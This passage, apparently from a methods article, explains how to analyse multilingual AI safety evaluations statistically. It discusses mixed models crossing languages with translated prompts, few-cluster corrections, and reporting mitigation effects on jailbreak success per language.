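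Other mitigations vary across languages in different ways. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes Soteria, which lowered attack success on one benchmark to 5–15% in languages with much training data and to 10–20% in the rest. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's weights without further training produced especially large gains in languages with little training data, where the original models were often unsafe. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a mitigation tested in English will be either weaker or equally strong in other languages.

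Baselines are also hard to predict. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared English attacks with translations in up to 60 languages. Translation raised the average success rate from 0% to 13.7% against one Olmo model and lowered it from 13.0% to 5.3% against a Llama model. These baseline differences cancel in a test that compares conditions within each cluster.

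### Related languages

Languages may not be independent clusters either. Vij and colleagues included both Cantonese and Mandarin Chinese, and found that the tested models sometimes switched to similar languages in Cantonese and Malay. An evaluator may learn little more from two closely related languages than from one.

A second experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues gives some idea of how results in different languages vary together. They trained the smaller Llama model 12 times, once on each language, and tested every version in all 12 languages. They note that Polish and Czech gave similar results across these versions, as did Spanish and Portuguese. Some of that similarity arises because certain versions were safer in every language, which is the average effect, not a sign of dependence.

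The differences that matter are those left after subtracting each version's average over the 12 languages. They correlate at 0.86 between Spanish and Portuguese and 0.65 between Polish and Czech. But they also correlate at 0.80 between Spanish and Polish, which are only distantly related, and at −0.75 between Spanish and Latvian. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 versions, and subtracting the averages pushes some correlations below zero. Still, language families look like a poor guide to which languages an evaluator should count as one.

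### Translated prompts make two kinds of cluster

If an evaluator writes new prompts for each language, the prompts are nested in languages: each prompt belongs to one language only. Translation creates a crossed design, in which every source prompt appears in every language. The model then needs terms for both:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + uᵢ + qⱼ + wᵢⱼ + (β₁ + sᵢ + rⱼ)x

Here i is the language, j is the source prompt, and x is 1 with the filter on and 0 with it off. The baseline depends on the language (uᵢ), on the source prompt (qⱼ), and on that prompt in that language (wᵢⱼ), which a bad translation could change. The filter's effect has its own deviation for each language (sᵢ) and each source prompt (rⱼ). In the R package lme4, the model is:

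harmful ~ filter + (1 + filter | language) + (1 + filter | prompt) + (1 | language:prompt)

Zhang and colleagues fitted a related statistical model, without a mitigation, to 1.9 million responses. It separates the difficulty of each prompt and each language, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language (the prompt-by-language term), and each AI model's strengths and weaknesses by language. Severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme prompt-by-language terms, but translation quality explained only about 1% of their variance.

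With K languages and J source prompts, each run once with and once without the filter, the average effect has a variance of about

ω²/K + ψ²/J + 2v/(KJ)

where ψ² is the variance of rⱼ and v is 1/[p(1 − p)], as before. With separate prompts in every language, the middle term would be ψ²/(KJ). The difference is small when there are many source prompts. With five languages, 400 source prompts, a 10% rate of harmful responses, ω = 0.2 and ψ = 0.5, the three terms are 0.008, 0.0006 and 0.011.

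A t-test on the five language effects leaves out the middle term altogether, because the shared prompts shift every language in the same direction. Products on one base model have the same problem, but with languages the evaluator can make this shared shift negligible by using enough source prompts.

### Subjects and questions in a model comparison

Mandujano Reyes compared six models in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (August 2026). A random intercept for each of the 1,497 questions clearly reduced the standard error of the difference between two models, but one for each of the 14 subjects hardly reduced it.

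The standard error of the difference between two models is √(2σ²/n), where σ² is the variance left over after the random effects and n is the number of questions. A hard subject lowers all six scores, so its effect cancels in the difference. But subjects accounted for only 0.011 of a total variance of 0.194, and removing this from σ² barely changes the standard error. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for another 0.057, which the question term removes from σ², lowering it from 0.183 to 0.127.

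Mandujano Reyes attributes the weak effect of the subject term to subjects being crossed with models. Questions are also crossed with models, so the sizes of the variances are a better explanation. If subjects had differed much more in difficulty, a subject intercept would also have reduced the standard error substantially.

Neither term allows one model's lead over another to vary by subject. The test of whether the six models differ has 7,480 denominator degrees of freedom, (1,497 − 1) × (6 − 1), which comes from the number of questions, not the number of subjects. That is appropriate for ranking the models on these 14 subjects. To support a claim about subjects in general, the mixed model would need a random effect for each combination of model and subject, and a comparison of two models would then have about 13 degrees of freedom.

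Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B differ by 3.8 points in the data. If such gaps had a standard deviation of 5 points across equally large subjects, the standard error would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 points and the t-statistic would be 2.0, below the cut-off of 2.16. The paper doesn't report how much the gaps varied, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold in new subjects.

The paper also describes a software default that could easily mislead an evaluator with few clusters. For linear mixed models fitted to more than 3,000 observations, the R package emmeans, which compares fitted averages, does not calculate Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger degrees of freedom and uses the normal distribution instead. Six products with 500 prompts in each of two conditions make 6,000 observations, so an analyst who fitted a linear model with all the right random effects could still get the wrong cut-off.

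### Prompt families and attack types

An evaluator can usually run every prompt with and without a mitigation, so whole-cluster assignment is rarely an issue for prompt families, but a lack of independence often is. *GYROval* ran each scenario 30 or 50 times at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the 6,338 to 11,200 responses per model were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones. Prompts that differ by a few words are a less extreme case than exact repeats, but they still share a template.

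Large benchmarks often have so many prompt families that the small-sample correction hardly matters. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 harmful requests into 216,486 harmful and harmless prompts by translating them, rewording them and swapping key terms. If the 200 original requests are the clusters, the t cut-off is about 1.97. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that handles this case by resampling whole clusters, such as repeated answers to one question or several questions about one passage. This method suits hundreds of clusters, but with five languages as the clusters, its error rate would be close to the 15% of an uncorrected maximum-likelihood Wald test.

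The correction matters again for claims about types of attack. Vij and colleagues used 251 jailbreak prompts from 16 types of injection, and Krasnodębska and colleagues used ten attack styles. Attackers keep inventing new types, so a company that wants its filter to work next year has good reason to treat the tested types as a sample. With 16 types, there are 15 degrees of freedom and the cut-off is 2.13. With ten, there are 9 degrees of freedom and the cut-off is 2.26.

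A test with few languages and few templates has both problems at once. Suppose a company runs the same 400 prompts in five languages, with and without a filter that has no effect on average. As before, the harmful-response rate is 10% and ω is 0.2, but the filter's effect now varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.5. The company runs a t-test on the five language effects, with the correct 4 degrees of freedom, and makes a claim about new languages and new templates:

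| Templates behind the 400 prompts | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 5% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 5 | 22% |

To support this claim, the analyst has to include random slopes for both languages and templates. The analyst then can't get the degrees of freedom from a simple count, because the standard error combines two variances, each estimated from its own small sample. Satterthwaite's method can combine them for linear models, but it has a weaker record with few clusters and binary outcomes. Writing 100 different templates would be safer than writing five and relying on any correction.

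Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one category of harmful request generally refuse the others, so good results in 18 harm categories are much weaker evidence that a model is safe than 18 independent results would be.

### Correcting for few clusters or reporting each one

When an evaluator picked the clusters and tested each one with and without the mitigation, there is a strong case for reporting each cluster's effect separately. A corrected interval would describe a wider set of clusters that nobody has defined, and an average can hide the most important result. After English-only training, the larger Llama model gave harmful responses to 5.1% of prompts on average across the 12 languages, but to 19.8% in Slovenian.

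The argument for correcting is that people will generalize from the results anyway. A company might test a filter in five languages because testing 40 is expensive, then switch it on in all 40. Reporting five separate effects, each with a narrow interval based on hundreds of prompts, makes that decision look safer than it is. In the five-language example, the evidence looked far stronger when the analysis assumed the same effect in every language.

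Some generalization to new languages is also possible. When Zhang and colleagues left a language out of the fitting, their model ranked a randomly chosen safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% in their main test.

The design settles part of the disagreement. If the company assigned the filter to whole products, it cannot report a separate effect for each product and must always apply the correction. If it tested every cluster with and without the filter, it should always publish the separate effects. A corrected average is worth adding as a main result when the company can name the wider set of clusters and explain why the tested ones resemble it.

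Random selection is the best such explanation, and it takes little effort. A company that supports 40 languages could draw ten of them at random, perhaps after grouping them by amount of training data. It would then have a defined population, and because it tested a quarter of that population, it could reduce the between-language part of the variance by a quarter. A company that chose its languages for convenience can still calculate the corrected interval, but should present it as a sensitivity analysis, as Awuni and colleagues did with their three prompt families. If all the clusters run on one base model, the claim should name that model.
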